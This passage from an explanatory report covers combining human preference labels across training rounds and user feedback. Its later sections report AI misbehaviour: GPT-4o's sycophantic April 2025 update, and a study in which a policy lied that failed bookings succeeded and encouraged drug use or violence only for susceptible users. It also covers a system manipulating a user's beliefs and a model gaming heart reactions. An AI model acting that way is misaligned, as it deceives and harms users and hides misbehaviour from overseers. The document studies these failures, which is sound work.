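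Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19 per cent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the other 81 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average value is then 0.19, against about 0.08 for every other answer. Yet A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because a value ten times as large raises the chance of a vote by much less than ten times. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can find A from the labels, however many there are. When k is 4.6, the worst-case distortion of any such method is at least 2.34, so the policy may deliver only 43 per cent of the best average value.

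For a Bradley–Terry reward model trained without a KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion can exceed this minimum but never its square, which is 5.5 for the same k. With a limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, the worst case grows exponentially with k. If the developer also draws the two answers in a pair jointly instead of independently, distortion has no upper bound. The same bounds apply to DPO.

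The proof for the KL case is especially relevant to old rounds. Suppose an answer C appears in nearly all the labels, but the starting policy almost never writes it. The KL limit keeps C rare, so in practice the new policy can choose only between the other two answers, A and B. Suppose also that 96 per cent of users value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4 per cent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0.

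| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against C | A wins 4.6% |
| B against C | B wins 4.9% |
| A against B, if anyone asked | A wins 70% |

Nearly every label involves C, an answer the policy can no longer use, so the fit scores B slightly above A. A policy trained hard on those scores will write B, although 70 per cent of comparisons would favour A and A's average value is about five times B's. This happens even though the labels are accurate and the users haven't changed.

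A developer is in this position when the pool contains many comparisons with answers from earlier policies. Fresh labels on the starting policy's own answers avoid this mismatch, but Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion could then be, only that it can still exceed 2.34. A pool of old and new labels lies between these two cases, and the experiments with pooling suggest that the extra data is usually worth having.

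The same problem affects public rankings of models. Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes and samples new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that such a ranking can be very sensitive to which models are compared with each other. A developer who ranks the policies from successive rounds in this way should therefore compare each policy with the same set of opponents.

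### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback as an alternative that doesn't give each answer a score. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts the chance that raters prefer the first. The policy then plays a game against a rival policy, and training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

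the smallest result, over rival policies π′, of [P(π over π′) − τ × KL(π) + τ × KL(π′)]

Here P(π over π′) is the chance that raters prefer an answer from π to one from π′, and τ sets the size of each policy's KL penalty. If the penalty is negligible, raters prefer the resulting policy's answers to those of any rival policy at least half the time.

In the example with 60 and 40 per cent of raters, A beats both B and C by majority vote. Nash learning therefore chooses A whether or not C is available. It also chooses A in the example with the KL limit, because the only realistic rival writes B, which loses to A 70 per cent of the time. More comparisons with C make the estimates for those pairs more precise but give C no extra influence on the choice between A and B. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, 2.34 in their example, whatever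 the KL limit and however the developer samples the pairs.

The Nash method's result can still depend on which answers are available. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If C is removed, the policy always gives A. The method also doesn't correct the reversal caused by pooling rounds. If raters preferred A to C 90 per cent of the time in a small round and 40 per cent in a large one, the preference model still learns something close to the pooled 44.5 per cent.

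In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared a preference model, which judges two answers together, with a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each answer separately, on the same data. Using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the preference model chose the better answer in 94.8 per cent of reasoning pairs on a public benchmark, against 87.8 per cent for the reward model. On ordinary chat, the reward model was slightly ahead, at 99.4 per cent against 98.9. These results support judging two answers together, but they don't show that real raters' preferences are cyclic or that raters would prefer a policy trained by the Nash method.

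Nash learning also needs fresh labels because, as Ye and colleagues point out, a preference model, like a reward model, is accurate only near its training data. Policies can be far apart. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. The guarantee from Gölz and colleagues, by contrast, assumes that there are enough labels to estimate the win rate of every pair.

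### Whether generalising across prompts removes the problem

All these examples use only three answers, far fewer than anyone would use to train a reward model. A typical dataset has one label for each of many thousands of pairs, so the reward model must learn what good answers have in common. It can learn from one prompt that raters dislike invented facts and apply this to another. How often raters compared two particular answers then matters much less, and a comparison they never made may resemble hundreds that they did. Gölz and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of learning, and the Borda theorem excludes it by assuming that each answer's score can be set independently.

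The objection holds when only a few particular answers have uneven counts, but not when the same conflict occurs in many prompts. If most raters prefer detailed answers, a minority prefers brief ones, and refusals become rare after round two, the pattern in the three-answer example can appear in thousands of prompts, and the model will generalise it as readily as any other pattern.

A more powerful reward model doesn't solve the problem either. If its features are too limited to fit the labels, its rankings can contradict even unanimous preferences, as Ge and colleagues showed. If it can fit any labels and has plenty of them, it comes closer to meeting the conditions of the Borda theorem, under which the ranking depends on which answers are available. Even a model that recognised each round and applied that round's standard would have to favour one standard or mix them for a new conversation.

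The proofs show that these failures can occur, but not how often. A developer can look for them by grouping the pairs by the broad kinds of answer they compare, such as brief answers against refusals, and retraining the reward model with equal weight on each group in each round. If the ranking of two kinds of answer reverses, the labels probably contain too few direct comparisons between them. In the pooled example, the developer would learn more about whether raters prefer A or B from even 100 direct comparisons of the two than from any reweighting of their comparisons with C.

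## Correcting for changes in raters, instructions and preferences

Labels from two rounds can conflict because the developer rewrote the instructions, because the raters were different or more tired, or because the same raters changed their minds. A correction that suits one of these cases can do harm in another. For example, giving older labels less weight makes sense if raters now want something different, but if the raters in the later round were just tired, it shifts weight from good labels to bad ones.

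| What changed | Effect on the older labels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Some contradict the current standard | Re-rate or drop the pairs that the new wording affects |
| The people rating | They reflect a different mix of skills and tastes | Calibrate newcomers, or use weights to hold the mix constant |
| Raters' attention | None, but the newer labels are noisier | Shorter sessions, and less weight for labels from tired stretches |
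| The answers, which are now harder to tell apart | None | No correction |
| Raters' values or expectations | Some no longer match what raters want | More weight for newer labels, if the newer view should count |

Raters agree less often as the policy improves because the pairs become harder to judge. A developer who mistakes this for rater drift may discount the early rounds. But those rounds contain the clearest comparisons in the project, and better answers in later rounds don't make the earlier labels wrong.

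### Why a stricter round doesn't change the labels

Suppose June's raters have become stricter and would take one point off every answer. If c is the change in a round, here −1, each answer's score becomes s(A) + c. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores:

(s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) = s(A) − s(B)

If stricter raters score every response lower by the same amount, that amount cancels when they compare two responses, so they make the same choices. A developer therefore doesn't need to correct preference labels for general harshness, and couldn't estimate it from them either. For the same reason, adding a separate constant for each round to the reward model doesn't change the loss.

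A change between rounds can alter the labels only if it affects the two answers differently or changes how reliably raters act on the difference between them. The simplest version of the second case multiplies the difference by a scale k for the round:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (s(A) − s(B))))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, raters choose A 73 per cent of the time when the scale k is 1 and 62 per cent when k is 0.5. A lower scale makes choices noisier, but raters still choose the better answer more often than the worse one. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from these two rounds and ignores the scale, the reward model learns a difference of 0.74 instead of 1. For near-ties, it takes four labels from the noisier round to provide as much information about the difference as one label from the other round.

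The labels determine only k multiplied by the score difference. If raters' choices in the June round are closer to even, k may have fallen, or the answers in that round may be closer in quality. Having raters judge the same pairs in every round separates these explanations, because the answers in those pairs don't change.

Preferences can reverse when raters give different weights to an answer's features. Suppose the score is

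s(A) = w₁ × length + w₂ × accuracy

with a weight of 1 on accuracy in both months, while the weight on length goes from 0.4 in March to −0.4 in June. Answer A is one unit longer than B.

| Accuracy of B compared with A | March raters choosing A | June raters choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 higher | 55% | 35% |
| 1 higher | 35% | 20% |

The majority preference changes on the first pair but not on the second, where accuracy matters more. The March labels for pairs like the second still favor the right response, so the developer has no reason to discard the whole round.

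### Changed instructions

A change in instructions is the easiest to correct because the developer knows when it happened and what the new wording is. If the new instructions ask for brevity, the affected pairs are those whose answers differ noticeably in length. The developer can have current raters judge these pairs again or drop them from the training set.

Developers should select pairs by their answers, not by their labels. Suppose the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 old comparisons. Dropping those 600 because they contradict the new instructions leaves 400 pairs in which the shorter answer always won. The reward model would then learn that shorter is always better, even if raters under the new instructions still choose the longer answer 40 per cent of the time.

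Re-rating an old pair costs about as much as rating a new one, but a new pair contains the current policy's answers. Re-rating is therefore most worthwhile for answers the developer can no longer collect easily, such as insults or dangerous advice that only the early policies wrote.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by changing the instructions as little as possible. Nie and colleagues credit this practice for the compatibility of Meta's rounds, but they didn't test the explanation, which would have required collecting some labels under different instructions at the same time. Meta changed its questions about each answer over time, but it always asked raters whether the answer was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a stock phrase. Keeping some questions fixed is worth copying because it lets developers compare raters' responses across rounds, even when the rest of the task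 has changed.

### New raters and tired raters

New raters need calibration before their labels enter the training set. They can judge pairs that experienced raters have already judged, see where they differ and discuss the reasons. This should bring them closer to the others if they have misread the instructions, but if they understand the task and still prefer, for example, shorter answers, more training would only teach them to hide that preference.

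When the mix of raters changes between rounds, the developer can weight the labels to hold it constant. Suppose raters who like brevity supplied 30 per cent of March's labels and 60 per cent of June's, and the developer wants their labels to make up half the total weight in each round. Each of their labels gets a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 in March and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 in June. The other raters' labels get 0.71 and 1.25. Hiring a different mix of raters then no longer changes the overall preference for brevity. This method requires a record of who gave each label, enough raters of each kind in both rounds, and a decision about what the mix should be.

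Raters get tired, so a measure of their reliability should be able to change within a session. Mou and colleagues built one for systems that either answer a question themselves or pass it to a human expert. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one item to the next, uses whether the expert's last checked answer was right to decide whether to send the expert the next item. In tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed a standard system that ignored time. The experts were simulated, although for the everyday images their accuracy rose and fell as real people's did.

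The same idea could be used to weight preference labels. If a rater's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent in the third hour, their weight in a reliability-weighted vote should fall from 2.20 to 0.85. But the network requires a record of which recent answers were right, and most preference labels have no answer key. Hidden repeats and agreed test pairs can substitute for one, but they are too sparse to track one rater closely. With 20 test pairs, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of almost 7 points. It is more practical to pool all raters, estimate how repeat agreement falls over a session, and then shorten the sessions.

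### Non-stationary direct preference optimisation

When raters' preferences have changed, the developer can give newer labels more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this into DPO and called the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. They assume a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's score can depend on the date. Training aims to recover only the current scores, and each label counts for less the older it is:

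loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × ln P(chosen over rejected)

T is the current time step, t is the step when the rater gave the label, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. P is the usual DPO probability. Labels from the latest step get a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by γ for each earlier step. The method approaches plain DPO as γ approaches 1. The same weights also work for training a separate reward model.

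A sliding window is a simpler alternative that gives full weight to the last few rounds and none to the others. The table compares the two for six rounds of equal size.

| Round | Pooling | Discount of 0.7 | Window of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (newest) | 16.7% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 11.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 8.2% | 0% |
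| 1 (oldest) | 16.7% | 5.7% | 0% |

With unequal weights, the data are worth fewer labels than the developer paid for. The usual measure of how many is

effective number of rounds = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For a discount of 0.7, this is 2.94² / 1.93 = 4.5 rounds. The discount makes the old labels less influential but loses the equivalent of one and a half rounds. The window of three loses three rounds.

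Son and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall short of the best policy's. The proof covers policies that score each answer with a weighted sum of its features. It requires that the labelled answers cover the relevant features and that every time step contributes a similar number of labels. Preferences may change suddenly or gradually, but the total change must stay below a known limit B. The bound shrinks in proportion to

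√B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels. If B stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Comparable bounds for methods that assume fixed preferences shrink with n^(−1/2), so halving them takes only four times as many.

The theory also gives a value for the discount:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where d is the number of features. More drift calls for a lower γ. A developer seldom knows B, so the formula is more useful as an explanation than as a setting to copy.

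### How NS-DPO did under simulated drift

In the smallest experiment by Son and colleagues, each answer had eight features and there were 20 labels at each of 100 time steps. The simulated preference was fixed for the first third of the steps, changed gradually during the second and stayed at its new value for the last. Plain DPO was the worst at predicting current choices. NS-DPO was more than 80 per cent accurate for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the final stable period, eventually did about as well but needed more training. Longer windows did worse because they included labels from before the change had finished.

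The choice of discount may matter more for a language model than it seems to here, because this problem was very small. At a discount of 0.5, the discounted labels together count as only about 60 labels, or three time steps' worth. That may be enough to learn eight weights, but a language model has far more to learn from its labels. The window did well only because the researchers knew when the change had ended.

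They then trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of simulated change:

- In 10,000 comparisons of answers to opinion-survey questions, preferences moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60 per cent of current choices, compared with about 55 per cent for methods that assume fixed preferences.
- In another 10,000 comparisons, the labels switched from one reward model's choices to another's at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100.
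- In 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate than plain DPO.

When preferences changed suddenly, its lead reached about 20 points if the switch came late and reversed most of them. This is because of how the labels are weighted. With the discount of 0.95 that the researchers used for the second dataset, labels from after the switch have the following shares of the total weight.

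| First step with new preferences | Share of labels from after the switch | Share of weight in NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the switch at step 81 reverses every preference, 80 per cent of plain DPO's labels are wrong and it learns the old standard, while NS-DPO still gives most of its weight to correct labels. However, on this dataset plain DPO did about as well as NS-DPO when 70 per cent or fewer of the pairs changed. The largest gains therefore come from conditions that few developers are likely to face, because new instructions or gradual changes in taste would rarely reverse so many judgements.

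The researchers also tried adding the time step to each prompt, so that plain DPO could learn a separate standard for each date, but this made no meaningful difference. A developer who labels each comparison with its round therefore can't assume the model will learn which standard is current.

For the harmlessness data, Son and colleagues set the discount with a formula that uses the true date of the change. A change at step 81, for example, gives a discount of 0.76, which leaves labels from around that step with less than a hundredth of the newest labels' weight. A developer who had to guess the date might get worse results. All the changes were simulated, and the tests measured whether the policy ranked pairs of existing answers correctly, not whether people liked the answers it wrote.

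*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also builds time decay into preference training, but within one long conversation, where the user's wishes can change from turn to turn. Deciding how much weight to give labels from earlier training rounds is a different problem.

### What discounting costs

Son and colleagues found that NS-DPO matched plain DPO in a test without drift and concluded that using it does no harm when preferences are stable. That test used 10,000 labels, which count as about 3,850 at a discount of 0.95, and this was apparently still enough. Discounting may hurt a reward model that is short of data. In the experiments with a fixed simulated rater described earlier, pooling did clearly better than using only the latest round.

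The table compares the disadvantages and benefits of each method. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time in rounds one to four, and 40 per cent in rounds five and six. The middle columns show each method's disadvantages if preferences had stayed the same. The last column shows its estimate after the change, when the correct figure is 40 per cent.

| Method | Effective rounds | Standard error, compared with pooling | Estimated share choosing the longer answer |
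|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 6.0 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Discount of 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.16 | 48% |
| Discount of 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.44 | 45% |
| Last two rounds | 2.0 | 1.73 | 40% |
| Latest round only | 1.0 | 2.45 | 40% |

A discount of 0.7 makes estimates 16 per cent less precise if nothing has changed. If preferences have changed, the discounted estimates are only just in the right direction. The window of two rounds gives the right answer, but only because it happens to match the date of the change.

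The more labels a developer has, the less outdated data it can tolerate. If each round has 100 labels that bear on length, pooling all six rounds gives a smaller expected squared error than using only the last two, as long as the change is below about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 such labels per round, the limit is about 0.4 points. Small projects should therefore usually pool, because random error is their main problem. Random error is already low in a large project, so even a small change in raters' standards can outweigh the benefit of old labels.

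Real rounds also differ in size. Llama 2's later batches were so much larger than the early ones that the newest labels dominated without any discount. If each label's weight had been multiplied by 0.7 for every later batch, the 5,561 comparisons in the first batch would have counted as about 54. A single discount also reduces the weight of old labels about invented facts as much as that of old labels about length, although raters may have changed their minds only about length.

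### Comparing only judgements made close together

Cancelling the constant helps more with scores than with preferences. If a rater gives one answer 70 out of 100 in March and another 60 in June, the rater may just have become stricter. Two scores given on the same afternoon reflect about the same strictness, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used this to train agents in three video games. They used an existing dataset in which 50 people continuously scored an agent's behavior as they watched it learn for 5 or 10 minutes. An earlier method called GUIDE trained a model to predict those scores. Ji and Chen found that a person could score nearly identical clips very differently at different times, and argued that people expect more as the agent improves. Random inattention could also produce such differences, and the researchers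 didn't test whether clips further apart in time received less similar scores.

Their method takes the scores of ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compares every pair. This produces 45 preference labels. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, the pair gets a soft label of 50 per cent. The researchers then train a Bradley–Terry reward model for each person and use it to guide the agent after the person has stopped watching.

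In the second version, all 50 reward models vote on each pair, and the share of votes becomes a soft label for training a new reward model.

| People providing the scores | One reward model per person | Voting by all reward models |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 with the highest cognitive test scores | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Best overall |
| All 50 | Slightly worse than GUIDE in one game | Best overall |

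In two of the games, voting beat rewards that experts had written by hand. Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed the short windows, removed the 5 per cent margin, or replaced the share of votes with a simple majority. Training one model on everyone's data worked better in the bowling game but worse in the two more complex ones.

Short windows correct for changes in overall strictness, but not for changes in what people value. Ji and Chen give the example of a person who first rewards exploring and later penalises it. Exploring would still be preferred in comparisons from the early minutes and penalised in those from the late minutes, however short the windows. The better results may therefore come as much from the extra training pairs and the margin as from removing drift. Ji and Chen also used the same window and margin for everyone.

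Ordinary preference labels for language models already have this protection, because the rater sees both answers at once. Projects that collect slider or star ratings should form pairs only from ratings that one person gave in one session, and should never use scores to rank an answer rated in March against one rated in June.

### A rule based on re-rating old pairs

A developer can decide what old labels should count for by having current raters judge a sample of them. If agreement between raters within each round is a, and the two rounds' labels match on a share m of the sample, the earlier formula for reversed judgements can be rearranged to give

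d = (a − m) / (2a − 1)

where d is the share of pairs on which the usual judgement has reversed. Suppose two raters in the same round agree 72 per cent of the time, but June's labels match March's on only 66 per cent of pairs. Then d = 0.06/0.44, or about 14 per cent.

If the reversals are random, they also suggest a weight. A share d of the old judgements now point the wrong way and cancel out an equal share that point the right way, so what is left is

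weight = 1 − 2d

In this example, the weight is 0.73. If the same share of judgements reverses at random in every round, the weight for labels two rounds old is 0.73², and so on. NS-DPO uses this pattern of weights. A discount of 0.7 is therefore right if 15 per cent of judgements reverse in each round, and a discount of 0.95 is right if 2.5 per cent do.

The next step is to find out whether the reversals really are random. An overall figure of 14 per cent could mean 4 per cent of factual pairs and 40 per cent of pairs that differ mainly in length. The developer should then keep the factual pairs at nearly full weight and re-rate or drop the others. A workable rule is:

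| Result of re-rating | What to do with the old labels |
|---|---|
| Matches between rounds are about as frequent as agreement within a round | Pool them at full weight |
| Reversals concentrate in one kind of pair | Re-rate or drop that kind and pool the rest |
| Reversals occur equally in every kind of pair | Give them a weight of 1 − 2d |
| June's raters agree with each other less on the old pairs than March's raters did | Keep them, and look for problems with June's raters or working conditions |

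If agreement within a round is 75 per cent, the earlier calculation for repeat agreement gives a sample of about 1,250 pairs in each group to detect reversals of 10 per cent, and about 330 to detect reversals of 20 per cent. A developer who wants to check several kinds of pair separately needs that many of each. Re-rating a sample is still much cheaper than re-rating everything, and the developer doesn't have to guess the discount. But the rule follows from the Bradley–Terry model and simple assumptions about reversals, and the simulated experiments don't show how well it would work with real raters.

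### Which preference counts when people change their minds

Re-rating can show that people now choose differently, but not that their new choices are better. Keswani and colleagues argue that training should reflect a considered change of mind but ignore one caused by tiredness. They suggest giving recent choices more weight when people have reconsidered, and using training methods that tolerate noise when people are tired. To tell the two apart, they recommend asking people for their reasons.

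A harder problem is that the AI system may have caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a person by a state of mind, θ, that determines how they score the system's actions and that those actions can alter. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100. Once he has seen it he becomes a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. A system could judge its actions by Bob's views at each moment or by the views he started with:

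current views: Σ s(action at time t, according to θ at time t)

initial views: Σ s(action at time t, according to θ at time 0)

If the system maximises the first total over more than two steps, it does best by turning Bob into a believer. The second total avoids this, but if Bob already believes in conspiracies when training begins, the system keeps showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns from a user who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

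There are good arguments for following either the earlier or the later views. The later person may know more and has to live with the results, while the earlier person judged before the system had any influence. In a third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. His case shows that the earlier view can be a poor guide even when no one has been manipulated.

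Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose views count. Each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could not act in many situations. They also found that a different story about the same scores could make the influence look welcome, so no formula that uses only the scores can separate education from manipulation. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first working out a theory of how to do it.

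Rounds of training can produce a milder version of Bob's case. Suppose the policy writes confident answers full of headings, and raters who read thousands of them come to expect that style. Their new labels favour it more strongly, and the next policy uses it more. Giving the newest labels the most weight speeds this up. Son and colleagues openly state that their method treats present preferences as the ones that matter most. But after the developer releases the policy, future users get a model trained on past preferences.

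A developer can look for this effect by having newcomers judge the fixed pairs alongside the returning raters. If the returning raters' preferences have shifted towards the policy's habits while newcomers choose much as the first raters did, exposure to the policy is a likely cause, though practice is another. The developer can then show returning raters their old and new choices together and ask which they stand by. A rater who has learned to spot invented references can usually explain the change, and the newer label is then the better one to train on. If raters can't point to anything in the answers that justifies the change, there is little case for letting the newer labels override the older ones.

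## Adding user feedback and checking the model after each round

Once a model is in public use, its developer also gets feedback from users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart, or carry on talking. This feedback costs almost nothing and comes from the people the model is meant to serve, so some developers have added it to the labels from paid raters. However, it rewards different things than the raters' labels do, so a developer who adds it needs better checks before each release.

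### What a thumbs-up measures

| | Paid comparison | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Raters, who judge every pair they receive | The few users who choose to react |
| What they compare | Two answers to the same prompt | Usually nothing, since they see one answer |
| What the signal rewards | The better answer under the instructions | An answer that pleased someone at that moment |

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of its messages. Hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the assistant, and users often added one as a friendly way to end a chat.

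The missing second answer matters a good deal. Suppose that

log odds of a thumbs-up = u + v

where u depends on the user and the conversation, and v on the answer. When one rater compares two answers, u cancels, just as a rater's general strictness does. When a user reacts to one answer, u stays in the label. If people give a thumbs-up to 10 per cent of answers in casual chat and 2 per cent in coding, a model can predict thumbs-up fairly well by recognising casual chat, without judging the answers at all.

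Nie and colleagues found this problem in the models they trained to predict how users would react to Meta's social chat characters. The models also relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. They favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but rarely to a clarifying question.

Continued conversation is even harder to interpret, because people write again both when an answer interests them and when it is wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied follow-up messages in two public collections of conversations. Later messages often contained complaints but seldom praise. In one collection, much of the praise came from users who were encouraging the model to break its safety rules. The researchers also used the complaints to write better answers for training, which helped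 on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### How a new signal can reverse a choice

A developer can combine several scores in a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user signal

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A explains the flaw, while answer B praises the plan and mentions the flaw in passing. A scores 2.0 for helpfulness, 1.0 for safety and 0.5 on the user signal. B scores 1.6, 1.0 and 2.0. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, the totals are:

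| Weight on the user signal | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.70** | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | **1.75** | 1.62 |
| 0.3 | 1.85 | **2.02** |

The choice reverses at a weight of about 0.19, although the raters' view of the two answers hasn't changed. The weight's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. If the next round's user-signal model spreads its scores twice as widely, a weight of 0.1 has the effect of 0.2, and B wins. A developer should therefore put the scores on a common scale after every retraining.

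Han and colleagues used the same three sets of weights to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but they applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding all three for every answer. They then tested each version live on randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
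|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 per cent rise means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

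The reward model had predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, and it also correctly predicted whether hearts would rise or fall for the two models trained on it. The problem was the assumption that more hearts meant better answers. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In the business-plan example, a minimum helpfulness score of 1.8 would rule out answer B at any weight.

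### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

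OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to how the model used memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted the reward signals or report a test without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from user feedback.

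The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its live tests measure usage, side-by-side preferences, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a poor way to detect problems caused by training on those same ratings.

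By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

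In its later account, OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It committed to blocking a release over problems with personality or reliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the live test looked good.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what can happen when training on user feedback continues. In each round, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers retrained the Llama model on those ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good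 or bad and so doesn't need pairs of answers.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the policy told users that it had made the booking, because they couldn't see the error and rated the false answer more highly. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user wanted approval for it. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, the policy learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else.

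Averages can easily miss this. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none from the affected 2 per cent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

The remedies were also unreliable. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy then began to talk users out of booking.

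The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a small group of users, but they can't show how many real users would give such feedback.

### Approval and agreement in real data

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a belief in persecution or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. They acknowledge that some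 people may want to defer to an assistant. Still, this is evidence from real users that approval can reward conversations that should worry a developer.

How much people reward agreement seems to depend on who they are and what they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

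| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Anthropic's 2022 labels | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The visitors rewarded agreement most where it was least appropriate. But the three groups also judged different prompts and answers, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from using users instead of paid raters.

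Most of a model's sycophancy may arise before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The models already had at least 92 per cent of their later sycophancy score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from pairs of answers, so the result is weak evidence about training on thumbs-up ratings. But it is a good reason to run the same sycophancy test before and after every stage, because a developer who tests only the finished model might blame the raters for sycophancy that the model learned from its example answers.

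### Version 12 of Meta's social chat model

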